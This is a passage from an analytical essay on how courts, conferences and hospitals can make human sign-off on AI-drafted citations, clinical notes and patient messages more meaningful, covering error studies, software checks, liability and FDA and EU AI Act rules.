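Maulsby's other objection is harder to answer. Most leading legal AI tools already supply links, and lawyers have still filed invented cases because they didn't open the links. Roberts's rule is meant to make lawyers search for each case, but if the AI fills in the links, they can comply without searching for or reading anything. Damien Charlotin, who runs the database of AI errors in court, supports the rule partly because some AI platforms don't provide links by default, but that reason weakens as more platforms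 do.

A tested link would prove that the case exists, no matter who supplied the link. The gate would guarantee that each citation matches a record, but not that a lawyer has looked at the case. It would still be useful, because it would have stopped the invented cases in *Mata*. But a court that wants lawyers to read their cases would need another measure.

The fourth premise is plausible, although no court appears to have measured the costs. Without a check at filing, opponents, clerks and judges have to check the citations, and courts may then hold hearings on penalties. Black describes *Landberg v. City of New York*, in which a judge criticized both the lawyer who had filed incorrect citations and the opposing lawyer, who had not told the court about them. Checking at filing would leave less of this work to the opponent, whose client usually pays for it.

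A gate can also shift costs onto people with less money. Maulsby warns that a rule requiring hyperlinks would burden small firms most. Daniel Ho of Stanford likes the idea but points out that links to paid databases are hard for outsiders to check. People without lawyers have the least access. According to Liu and colleagues, the federal courts' system charges by the page, and commercial providers routinely bill up to $100 per query.

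Roberts avoids this problem by exempting people without lawyers, but they make up a large share of the known cases. In early March 2026, according to eDiscovery Today, Charlotin's database had more than 400 cases involving Americans without lawyers, while American lawyers made up about a quarter of the total. The exemption would leave out many of the filers who most need help. If the court did the lookup, it could cover everyone without charging anyone for a database subscription.

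Canada has made checking citations easier with CanLII, a free public database of judgments from across the country. One Canadian tribunal wrote that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". American courts can't assume that checking is this easy. Even CanLII doesn't allow AI agents to access it, so an automatic checker would need its permission or another source.

The argument supports an automatic lookup that ends in a request for missing documents. It gives less support to an unenforced hyperlink rule or to refusing filings because a lookup failed. Maulsby would prefer more education for lawyers, and eDiscovery Today likewise calls fake citations "an education problem, not a technology problem". But education may not be enough, since the lawyer in one of 2026's best-documented cases was already teaching his colleagues about AI.

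### Removing the quotation marks

In January 2026, Richard Rollo signed a brief in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery. Five days after he filed it, his opponents told the court that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. The next day, Rollo admitted that he had used an AI tool to revise the text without verifying the citations, and he filed a corrected brief.

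In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.*, the judge, Will (2026), wrote that the correction "merely deleted quotation marks while preserving the fabricated legal synthesis". For example, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the principle that fiduciaries, people who must act in another's interest, almost always have personal financial stakes aligned with the entities they serve. *Perconti* is a real Delaware decision about using a company's money for personal benefit, but it does not contain this principle. Rollo nevertheless told the court that his authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced".

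*Perconti* would pass a test of whether the cited case exists, because the name and citation match. Software that matched quotations would have caught the invented ones in the first brief, but the corrected version had no quotation marks for it to check. The edit could therefore have turned a failing brief into a passing one without making it more accurate. If courts adopted automatic quotation checks, careless lawyers might learn to paraphrase. Only the last step, judging whether a case supports the claim it is cited for, could catch the claim about *Perconti*, and software is least reliable at that step.

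Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* reports that Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of the tool. He gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed without verifying the authorities himself. In November the court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally. It spared the firm, which had a policy requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. It didn't order more training for Rollo because he had already taken several courses and helped run the firm's own.

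Other rulings show why proving that a case exists isn't enough. In *An v. Archblock* (2025), the Delaware Court of Chancery found that a motion had cited a real case, *Terramar*, on the court's powers in disputes over discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial), but *Terramar* did not involve discovery. In *Hill v. Workday* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that a lawyer's duty of candor "cannot be met without reading and understanding the legal authorities".

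A successful lookup could make lawyers less likely to read the case. One tool in Black's survey, LawDroid CiteCheck AI, produces a color-coded report of valid and invalid cases. A hurried lawyer may take a "valid" mark to mean the case supports her argument, when it may only mean the case exists. A label such as "Case found, support not checked" would be safer, although some people will ignore it.

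### Checking references in scientific papers

Scientific publishing has gone further than the courts in automating reference checks. The task is easier in some ways, because papers usually list their references in one place and large indexes cover much of the literature. Reviewers seldom look up every reference, so invented ones can pass expert review.

Papers with citations that were probably fabricated passed peer review at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers. Its tool flagged references it couldn't find on the web or in academic databases, and its staff then checked each flag. They confirmed 100 probable fabrications in 53 papers, about 1% of those scanned. Each of those papers had already passed review by three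 to five experts.

The total depends on GPTZero's tool and staff, and it may be too low because the tool could have failed to flag some references. Even so, the result suggests that software can find errors that reviewers miss, and that a person can then remove the false flags. GPTZero says that ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, has hired it to check future submissions during peer review (Fortune, 2026).

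Some conferences already reject papers over invented references. ACL, a major conference on computer processing of language, requires authors to verify every citation. Its reviewers identified many nonexistent references, and the organizers rejected the submissions that contained them. In final checks before publication in 2026, the organizers used an automated system to help and still found more than 100 accepted papers that cited nonexistent work. A check at submission could have found at least some of these references before reviewers spent time on the papers.

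*HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found nearly 300 papers with nonexistent references at ACL and related conferences. It recommends giving authors the same checking tools as organizers, so that authors get a warning while they can still correct the reference. The paper also cautions that an invented reference doesn't prove that AI wrote it, because authors sometimes copy errors from other sources. Such a reference does suggest that the author never opened the cited work.

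Deciding what counts as an invented reference is hard. *HALLMARK* (2026) compared 20 configurations of citation-checking software on a test that included four kinds of error in references to real papers, such as the wrong venue or an incomplete list of authors. When the researchers counted flags on these references as false accusations instead of successes, 16 of the 20 configurations changed rank and a different one came first. A conference that chooses the highest-scoring checker could therefore accuse researchers of fabrication because they cited a preprint as the published version.

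*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing-education research, required more than a failed search to call a reference fabricated. The researchers searched by title for 904 references that software had not linked to a known publication and found no match for 239. They counted a reference as fabricated only if repeated manual searches also found no matching publication and it contained verifiably false details. A reference that only left out an author or a venue did not count. This standard protects honest authors but may miss fabrications that cannot be proven.

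Researchers also disagree about what should happen to the paper. After the NeurIPS findings, Jessica (2026), in *Machine learning research is not serious research*, asked whether conferences should retract papers with invented references or let the authors correct them. Correction is fairer to an author who copied one bad entry, but as *Leiske* shows, an author may replace an invented reference with a real one and leave the unsupported claim in place.

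The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, can now suspend authors for a year if they submit unchecked AI output, including references to nonexistent papers. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that the threshold is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". According to The Next Web, moderators must find the evidence and the chair of the subject section must confirm it.

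The second look protects authors from a ban based on one failed search, but it also limits how many papers arXiv can police. Research-integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) supported the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale. An automatic check at upload could cover every paper if authors only had to correct or document the references it couldn't find. Moderators would decide on suspensions.

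## Sign-off on AI-drafted notes and messages in medicine

Hospitals rely on a clinician to read and sign each AI draft because no public database records what a patient said, such as whether they mentioned chest pain. Courts and conferences, by contrast, can check citations against records that others keep of cases and publications.

### From speech to a signed note

An AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the visit note. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, Meijer and de Jong (2026) describe how one works in their cardiology clinic in Amsterdam. The doctor opens the patient's chart, asks for consent to record, and taps a phone that acts as a microphone. After the visit, speech recognition software transcribes the recording, and a language model turns the transcript into a structured note. The draft appears in the chart within about a minute, and the doctor corrects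 and signs it. The system deletes the recording after a week.

Errors can arise at each step. The Amsterdam software once transcribed the stomach drug pantoprazole as "plantenzorg", Dutch for "plant care". The language model can also misinterpret a correct transcript or leave out something important. The conversation itself can contain errors. In the simulated visits described in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, two scribes carried 55% and 60% of the interpreters' errors into the note. Doctors also have to add any findings they didn't say aloud.

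Replies to patients have a shorter sign-off process. When a patient writes through the hospital's online portal, a language model drafts a reply that the clinician can edit before sending, and pressing "send" counts as signing off.

### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patient messages. They gave 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area 18 messages with drafts, and asked them to edit the drafts as needed and "send" them. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one had a drug's name wrong and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines. A third did not flag the urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth described a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication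 of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. At least 13 missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unchanged, so at least four others edited each draft but left the error in. A hospital that counted edits to see whether its doctors were checking drafts would not have detected those failures.

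Three quarters of the physicians agreed that the drafts were safe to use, and 90% agreed that they were trustworthy. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound.

The simulation included only 20 physicians, so a miss rate of 65% is compatible with a true rate from about 43% to 82%, and the four errors tested don't represent every kind of mistake. The patients were fictitious, so nobody could come to harm, and the physicians had no history with them to draw on. Every physician worked from AI drafts, so the study didn't measure how many of the same errors they would have made writing alone. Still, it shows that practising physicians can miss dangerous errors even when their only task is to review and edit.

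Much less evidence exists for visit notes. *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026) points out that published research on scribes measures time and workload, not whether clinicians catch the errors. *For the record*, a review by O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. That is encouraging, but a speech-recognition error such as "plant care" in a list of heart drugs is easy to spot, whereas a language model's inventions usually read like ordinary medicine.

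### How often scribes get it wrong

Researchers have measured AI scribes' errors in very different ways. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had 50 doctors examine 450 notes that a 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote from mock consultations. Two doctors checked each of the 12,999 sentences in the notes against the transcript and searched the 49,590 transcript sentences for relevant ones that the notes left out. The researchers were developing their own product.

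*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot in California in July and August 2024. Thirty-one physicians volunteered to use an AI scribe, which drafted 7,545 notes, and they rated 356 drafts from their own visits. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) reports an Australian trial that also began in July 2024. Of 100 clinicians surveyed who had access to a scribe for 16 weeks, 43 replied.

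Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report the most recent figures in *One note in three*. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes in June and August 2026. An AI model searched the 565 notes for errors. The same model and one from another company then tried to refute each important finding, and a third model decided when they disagreed. The researchers counted only the findings that survived. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in another sample.

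| Systems and date | Invented content | Omissions | Any error counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, 2023 version | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences | Not given |
| California pilot, 2024 | 11.5% of notes | 18% of notes | 32% of notes |
| Australian trial, 2024 | 47% of responding staff had seen it | Not given | Not given |
| Three commercial scribes, 2026 | Not given per note | 15.4% of notes | 31.3% of notes |

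The 1.47% in the top row is the share of sentences that were invented. The notes averaged 29 sentences, so if the invented ones were spread at random, about 35% of notes would contain at least one (1 − 0.9853²⁹). They probably cluster in the worst notes, which would lower that share.

The Australian 47% is a share of staff, so it could be high even if few notes contained made-up content. The clinicians averaged 75 recorded consultations each. If they had all used the scribe equally, noticeable made-up content in about 1% of notes would have been enough for roughly half of them to see some.

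A scribe's error rate also depends on who judges the notes and by what standard, so it means little without that information. The California physicians could report only the errors they noticed, so a note counted as correct if they missed an invented detail. In the study by Fox and colleagues, the reviewers' strictness depended on their instructions. When the researchers had a fifth of the notes reviewed again, the panel that tried to refute every finding confirmed errors in 27.8% of them. A reviewer told to keep anything a reasonable person would want corrected found errors in 96.5% of the same notes.

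The three scribes were tested without access to a patient record, and some of their errors were invented names, sexes and dates that a hospital system could have filled in. Excluding these errors lowers the share of notes with an error from 31.3% to 24.8%.

Medicines and allergies made up the largest group of errors in the 2026 notes. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) also reports that 12 of 20 scribes approved by the province recorded a different drug in tests from the one the doctor had prescribed. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) quotes a consultant who objects that those tests were several years old and that newer systems are better. Newer systems may well be better, but the scribes behind the 2026 notes still got medicines wrong.

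Invented statements are more dangerous on average than omissions, but omissions can do more damage in total. Asgari and colleagues judged that 44% of the invented sentences could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. Omissions were so much more common that they accounted for 286 of these serious errors, compared with 84 for inventions.

### Making the signature mean more

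Under their guidelines, Ontario doctors were supposed to review AI scribe notes, but the software did not make them confirm that they had. The auditor recommended that vendors add a mandatory attestation, and the province's procurement agency agreed to study whether this is feasible. However, a doctor can click to attest while an invented allergy is still in the note. Designers could instead link each sentence to the recording, block the signature until the doctor has opened flagged statements, or make the doctor type the riskiest details.

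Omissions are a hard test for all of these safeguards. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) argues that a clinician can delete a false statement, but has to reconstruct the visit from memory to notice a missing one. The Biro simulation seems to contradict this, because its physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, according to Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. But those physicians could compare the draft with the patient's written message, whereas a doctor signing a visit note has no such text unless she opens the transcript.

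#### Links to the recording

A link lets the doctor click on a sentence in the note and hear the part of the visit it came from. This could expose examinations that never happened, which two of the three scribes recorded for telephone calls in the 2026 notes. In one call, the clinician said that an examination was impossible, yet the note described the patient's rash as if someone had examined it.

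The best evidence for links comes from tests with written sources, such as the small experiment in which people checked summaries against medical notes. That experiment did not test links to recordings, which take longer to hear than a sentence takes to read. A link also can't lead to something the note left out, confirm an examination the doctor did in silence, or correct an interpreter's mistake.

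Links from an AI-drafted note to its source recording stop working once the recording is deleted. The Amsterdam system keeps recordings for a week, and the vendor in a Hawaiian pilot kept them for 30 days. Deletion protects patients' privacy, but a specialist who reads the note two months later can't check it against the recording. According to *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption*, no standards exist for audit trails of how software generated a note.

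#### A signature that waits for flagged statements

With this design, a second AI system compares the draft with the transcript and flags doubtful statements, and the doctor can't sign until she has opened each one. She could still open them without reading them, and the checker may miss errors.

Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of such a checker on pairs of notes that differed by one error. When the error was an added or altered statement, the checkers scored the faulty note below the correct one in 79% to 94% of pairs. When the error was a missing fact, which leaves no words for the checker to examine, they did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Rewording the instructions did not solve the problem with missing facts.

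Detection improved when the researchers had the AI list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. The more sensitive version caught 36.9% of the notes that had an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. If 18 of every 100 notes left out something important, as in the California pilot, this version would flag about seven of them and about five complete notes. The other 11 incomplete notes would reach the doctor with no warning.

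The researchers tested only the checkers, not whether doctors catch more errors when a flag blocks their signature. The thresholds that worked on the test notes did not work on notes from commercial scribes, so a hospital would have to recalibrate the checker for the scribe it uses. Hard stops on drug orders have delayed treatment, so a flag should block the signature without delaying prescriptions or referrals.

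#### Typing the dangerous details

The doctor could also enter drugs, doses and allergies herself instead of accepting the scribe's version. In the closest trial, on patient identity, typing the patient's details prevented more errors than clicking to confirm them. A doctor usually knows what she has just prescribed, much as she knows which patient she means to treat. The software must hide its version until she has finished, or she may copy any errors in it.

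Clinicians still need to check AI-drafted notes even when the recording equipment improves. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe with a camera and a microphone on simulated medication histories. The scribe got only 2% of 2,160 details wrong, but one of those errors recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies.

Typing protects only the fields the doctor has to fill in. It would not catch an invented symptom elsewhere in the note, or a drug that both she and the scribe forgot. A compulsory allergy field at least makes a gap visible, provided "not asked" is one of the answers. Without that option, the field would encourage false entries, as compulsory pain assessments did.

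Software can block some errors without requiring the doctor to type anything. The appointment system already records which visits are telephone calls, so the scribe could omit the examination findings section from notes on those visits. A temperature that the patient took at home could go under "reported by patient". This would be a forcing function against invented examinations in notes on telephone calls, but not in notes on in-person visits.

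### Does checking use up the time saved?

Doctors adopt scribes to save time, but one in the Australian trial complained that double-checking "could take just as long as if you were writing it yourself". This is a serious objection because the savings are small. In the Hawaiian pilot, frequent users' time in notes fell from 7.14 to 5.63 minutes per appointment, a saving of about 91 seconds (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026, *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*). Raka and colleagues cite a study of 8,581 clinicians in which those who adopted scribes saved an average of 13 minutes per eight scheduled hours. With 20-minute appointments, that is about 32 seconds each.

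Those savings already account for whatever checking the clinicians did, which may not have been much. In Hawaii, clinicians made no edits to 21% of the notes they rated. They may have read those notes carefully and found them correct, so this doesn't prove neglect. But Meijer and de Jong, whose clinic cut documentation time by about 30%, concluded that skimming was unsafe and that doctors must read every line. In simulations that O'Kane and colleagues reviewed, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft.

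The evidence is weaker still for drafted messages. Researchers at Dartmouth analyzed more than 146,000 portal conversations between patients and their primary care physicians and compared AI drafts with what clinicians would write. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that the drafts were often too long, contained irrelevant or inaccurate details, or failed to ask the right question. When a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug wrote about persistent nausea, the AI suggested changing her diet, while her physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A physician can add a missing question to a draft quickly, but only after noticing that it is missing.

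A new training method reduced the estimated editing by 26%. The Dartmouth study shows that drafts often need work, but it did not time any clinicians, so it cannot establish that editing them takes longer than writing from scratch.

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined how 75 staff at a large New York health system used AI-drafted replies to patients from October 2023 to August 2024. They used only 19.4% of the drafts. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that never received one, so staff had many drafts to look at for no benefit. Sending a reply took staff slightly more steps, but replies still went out 6.76% faster. That figure measures how long patients waited and doesn't show how much working time staff saved.

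The New York result suggests drafting a reply only when a clinician asks for one. That would remove most of the wasted reading and leave more time to check the drafts that matter. For visit notes, the objection is persuasive against any design that makes doctors replay every sentence, but much less so against one that has them spend a few seconds checking a new drug, where an error could injure someone.

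### One medication line, step by step

In one consultation that Fox and colleagues ran through the commercial scribes, the clinician told the patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day. One scribe recorded "500mg up to four times daily", which cuts the daily maximum from 4,000 mg to 2,000 mg. A tired doctor could easily miss the error because the recorded dose looks normal.

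A design that combines typing with a link to the recording could handle the line like this:

1. Before the draft appears, the screen asks how many medicines the doctor started, stopped or changed. She enters "1".
2. The scribe has also found one medicine. The software hides the scribe's version and opens a blank entry.
3. She types paracetamol, 500 mg, up to two tablets, up to four times a day.
4. The software compares her entry with the scribe's. The number of tablets differs, so it plays the few seconds of the recording in which she gave the dose.
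5. She confirms her entry, and the software puts it in the note. If she has also written a prescription, the software checks that the two match.

The software never copies the AI scribe's dose into the note, so it can get there only if the clinician enters it. A link alone would have helped only if the clinician had suspected the line and clicked on it, and flags alone would have helped only if the checker had detected the missing tablet.

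The question in the first step is meant to catch omissions. If the scribe had left out the paracetamol, the software would have found no medicines where the doctor counted one, and would have prompted her to add it. The check fails if she forgets the same medicine. It also fails if she said the wrong dose aloud and then types it again, unless the prescription shows a different dose.

Counting changes does not catch errors in how the note lists medicines that the patient already takes. In the note from another consultation, a scribe replaced the ibuprofen that a patient took for menstrual cramps with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. The software could compare the existing medicines in the note with the list in the chart and prompt the clinician to check any that don't match. This would flag nifedipine, but it might also flag a correct entry for ibuprofen, because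 the chart may not list medicines bought without a prescription.

The doctor also needs a way to skip the step if the recording is unclear or someone calls her away. She could save the line as "dose not confirmed". The next reader would see that the dose is missing and could ask about it, instead of reading a plausible wrong number.

If each entry takes 15 seconds to type and one in ten needs another 20 seconds of listening, the average is 17 seconds per medicine. One changed medicine would use less than a fifth of the 91 seconds that frequent users saved per appointment in Hawaii, but five would use 85 seconds. A cardiology patient may take ten drugs, so the doctor should type only the new and changed ones, and the software should copy the rest from the chart.

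## Who must build the safeguard, and how to test it

A doctor can read an AI-drafted note carefully, but she can't make the software hide a dose until she has typed her own. Only the software's maker can build that step, and usually only her employer has the buying power to ask for it. The employer also decides how many patients she sees in a day, and so how long she has to read each note.

### The signer, the employer and the maker

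Most of the responsibility still falls on the person who signs. *Mata* and the later certification rules put it on the lawyer, and much medical writing puts it on the doctor. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, included thirteen papers that argued the clinician remains responsible. Two others pointed out that vendors and workflow designers increasingly influence what the clinician decides.

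Critics object that this blames the person with the least power to change the design. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives the example of a specialist who judges a thyroid lump to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and may be liable if the tool was right. She carries the risk either way, although the maker's product caused the dilemma. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that a clinician can't inspect the system's training data or modify its updates. *Clinician in the AI Loop*, an opinion piece from the consultancy Hardian Health, calls the clinician's check a "crutch" that lets manufacturers move risk from their products to their users.

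AHRQ warns that when a model rarely makes errors, clinicians may become less vigilant and miss the few that occur. A maker that makes its model more accurate without adding a safeguard may therefore weaken the clinician review it relies on.

The usual reply is that nobody can delegate professional judgment to a vendor. The American College of Physicians holds that AI should "complement and not supplant" clinicians' decisions, according to Medical Economics. This reply is especially strong for visit notes, because the doctor may be the only person who knows what she felt when she examined the patient's abdomen. She might also read the text less carefully if the vendor took responsibility for it.

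But the reply only settles who must decide whether the note is true. A nurse is responsible for giving a patient the right feed, but that doesn't make her responsible for designing the syringe connector. In interviews for *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, most participants in the UK agreed that clinicians should bear ultimate responsibility. Still, one doctor who signs treatment orders wanted to know how much of the blame for bad AI advice belongs to the people who built the tool.

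A sensible division gives each party the duties it can carry out. The gastroenterology review proposes that developers document a tool's limits and validate updates, that healthcare organizations test and monitor the tool locally, and that clinicians interpret its output for each patient. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* proposes much the same division and adds that the parties should agree on it before anyone uses the tool. For AI drafts, the maker would build the source links, blocks and logs, and the signer would judge the content. The employer would choose a tool with those features, give staff time to use them, and test whether errors still get through.

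Duke Health's *Comment* describes four conditions for real oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. A doctor can gain some of the knowledge herself, but the other three conditions depend mostly on her employer and the system's maker.

### Why makers leave these steps out

AI scribes sell because they save time. Frequent users in the Hawaiian pilot saved about 91 seconds per appointment, so a compulsory 30-second check would remove about a third of that saving. A hospital comparing two products would notice the lost time within a day, but it might never notice the errors the check prevented, because nobody counts wrong doses that didn't enter the record.

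Users tend to give poor ratings to designs that make them think, and a maker that adopts one may lose sales to a rival that doesn't. Most of the harm from a missed error falls on the patient, the client or the person who signed. The maker could still face lawsuits or damage to its reputation, but if a doctor signed the note, the maker can try to blame the doctor.

Buyers can change this by requiring the safeguard in the contract, as Ontario's auditor wanted the province to do with attestations. If every bidder must include the safeguard, including it puts no one at a disadvantage. Regulation can have the same effect if it applies to the tool and requires more than a notice.

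### The FDA's condition

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees software that counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision-support software from that category if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyze medical images or signals such as heart tracings, it must work with medical information, and it must support a professional's decision without dictating it. It must also enable the professional to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

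The FDA explains this criterion in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026. It recommends that makers state what information the software needs, describe in plain language how they developed and tested the software, and show the patient information relevant to its recommendation, including which data are missing or corrupted. The display should put the most relevant information first to avoid overload. The guidance isn't binding, and makers may meet the criterion in other ways.

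The criterion gives makers a reason to show their sources, since software that fails it remains a device under FDA oversight. But it concerns what a clinician can review, which may be far more than she does review, so a screen full of links that nobody opens might satisfy it. The guidance mentions usability testing only as something developers may need "in some cases".

The FDA does take human limits into account for urgent decisions. It treats software for a critical, time-sensitive task as failing the fourth criterion because the clinician probably won't have time to review anything. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. The same reasoning seems to apply equally to a doctor with forty routine notes to sign before going home, but the guidance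 doesn't address workload.

### Article 14 and its postponement

The European Union's AI Act addresses the problem more directly for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires makers to design these systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically.

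In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They see a considerable risk that makers will treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice. Notices did little in the trial with medical students. Because the article requires effective oversight, they argue that it should be read as requiring measures that work.

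Laux and Ruschemeier find that the EU AI Act divides the duties awkwardly. Article 14 makes the system's maker, which controls the interface and the instructions, responsible for awareness of automation bias. But workload, training and the working environment also affect overreliance, and the organization using the system controls those. Article 26 requires that organization to assign competent, trained people to oversight and support them, but doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think a court could read the two articles together and hold both parties responsible.

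But a maker that fears penalties for overreliance could design its product to make people reject more of its output, whether correct or incorrect. The employer would then pay for the wasted output, and the people affected by the decisions could lose the benefit of correct advice.

One paragraph of Article 14 comes close to a forcing function, though nothing similar applies to text. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, the organization may not act on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

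None of this binds makers yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the Digital Omnibus amendment, which came into force on 27 July, delayed them. According to the law firm CMS, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

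### Writing tools that escape both

Many of the tools that invent cases and symptoms fall outside both sets of rules. The FDA has no authority over legal software. Its fourth criterion is about whether a doctor can review the basis for a recommendation, and an AI scribe that only turns a conversation into a note makes no recommendations. The criterion becomes relevant if the scribe starts to suggest diagnoses.

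Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside body's assessment, or if it has a use listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act. A guide by the vendor Glacis (2026) states that pure transcription and summary generally fall outside the EU's medical device rules, so a scribe that does only these would not be high-risk as a regulated product. Annex III covers AI that helps judges research and interpret the law, but it doesn't list lawyers' drafting tools.

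| Tool | FDA's review criterion | EU's Article 14 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lawyer's tool for drafting briefs | Doesn't apply | Probably doesn't apply |
| Scribe that only transcribes and summarizes | Probably doesn't apply | Generally doesn't apply |
| Software that recommends treatments to doctors | Applies if the maker wants to avoid device rules | Applies from August 2028 if it is a device that needs outside assessment |
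| Legal research tool for judges | Doesn't apply | Probably applies from December 2027 |

General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the draft guidelines as presuming that a broadly marketed system has high-risk uses unless its maker has clearly and consistently excluded them. A maker that advertises its chatbot for legal research might not avoid the high-risk classification through a clause in its terms of service. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* explains that human involvement has no effect on the classification, so adding a human reviewer doesn't help either. The FDA is more lenient on this point. In its guidance, several examples of software that it doesn't intend to regulate depend on a clinician who will review, revise and finalize the output.

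The EU also exempts some tools that only improve finished human work. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of a writing assistant that polishes managers' completed promotion reports and creates no new content. The condition that it create no new content matters because Richard Rollo also used an AI tool to revise a text, and the brief he filed in *Leiske* contained fictitious citations.

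### Planting errors in the work

Someone has to find out whether the safeguard works when staff are tired and busy. Employers can't learn this by testing staff beforehand, because no validated test measures whether clinicians can recognize invented AI output, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026).

Airports have a method that could be adapted. Their X-ray software sometimes projects the image of a gun or a bomb into the picture of a real bag. The screener has to respond as if the threat were real, and the machine then reveals that it was a test. For AI-drafted notes, the procedure might go like this:

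1. The software picks one draft in 200 at random and stores an untouched copy.
2. It makes one change, such as doubling a dose, adding an examination or deleting a symptom.
3. The doctor reviews the draft in the usual way.
4. When she presses "sign", the software records whether she corrected the change, shows it to her and restores the original text.
5. She checks the restored passage, and only then does the note enter the record.

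Planting errors measures the share of them that people catch in their ordinary work. Unlike the retract-and-reorder measure, it can count errors that nobody noticed, because the software records where each error was planted. The result applies only to the kinds of error that the hospital plants, and it will overstate how many real errors people catch if the planted ones are easier to spot. The hospital should model them on errors that its own scribe has made, and report omissions separately. It should also count how often doctors change correct statements, because otherwise a doctor who distrusts everything would get a perfect score.

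Staff who are told about the tests will probably read more carefully, so the measured rate may be higher than the rate before testing began. This is welcome if the tests continue, but it would make a one-off test misleading.

Testing in a live record carries risks that a simulation doesn't. The doctor could phone in a prescription from the draft before she signs it, or a colleague could open the draft and act on it. A software fault could leave the false dose in the chart. The hospital would have to hide test drafts from everyone else, block orders based on them, and exclude urgent visits. Even then, the doctor might remember the planted detail instead of the real one. Someone who finds an allergy the AI really invented may also dismiss it as another test and not report it. The software should show them at once whether the error was planted.

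Law firms face a simpler version of the same danger. If a planted case reaches the court, the firm will have filed a citation it deliberately fabricated. The test is safest in an internal review well before filing, on a copy that the court's filing system can't accept.

Where these precautions aren't practical, an employer can plant errors in simulated work, as Biro and colleagues did with AI-drafted replies to patients. Nobody can be harmed, but people may behave differently when they know no patient is waiting.

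### What the logs can show

Software can also record how people review a draft, without planting anything. The obvious measures are how many source links they open, how long they take before signing, and how much of the text they change.

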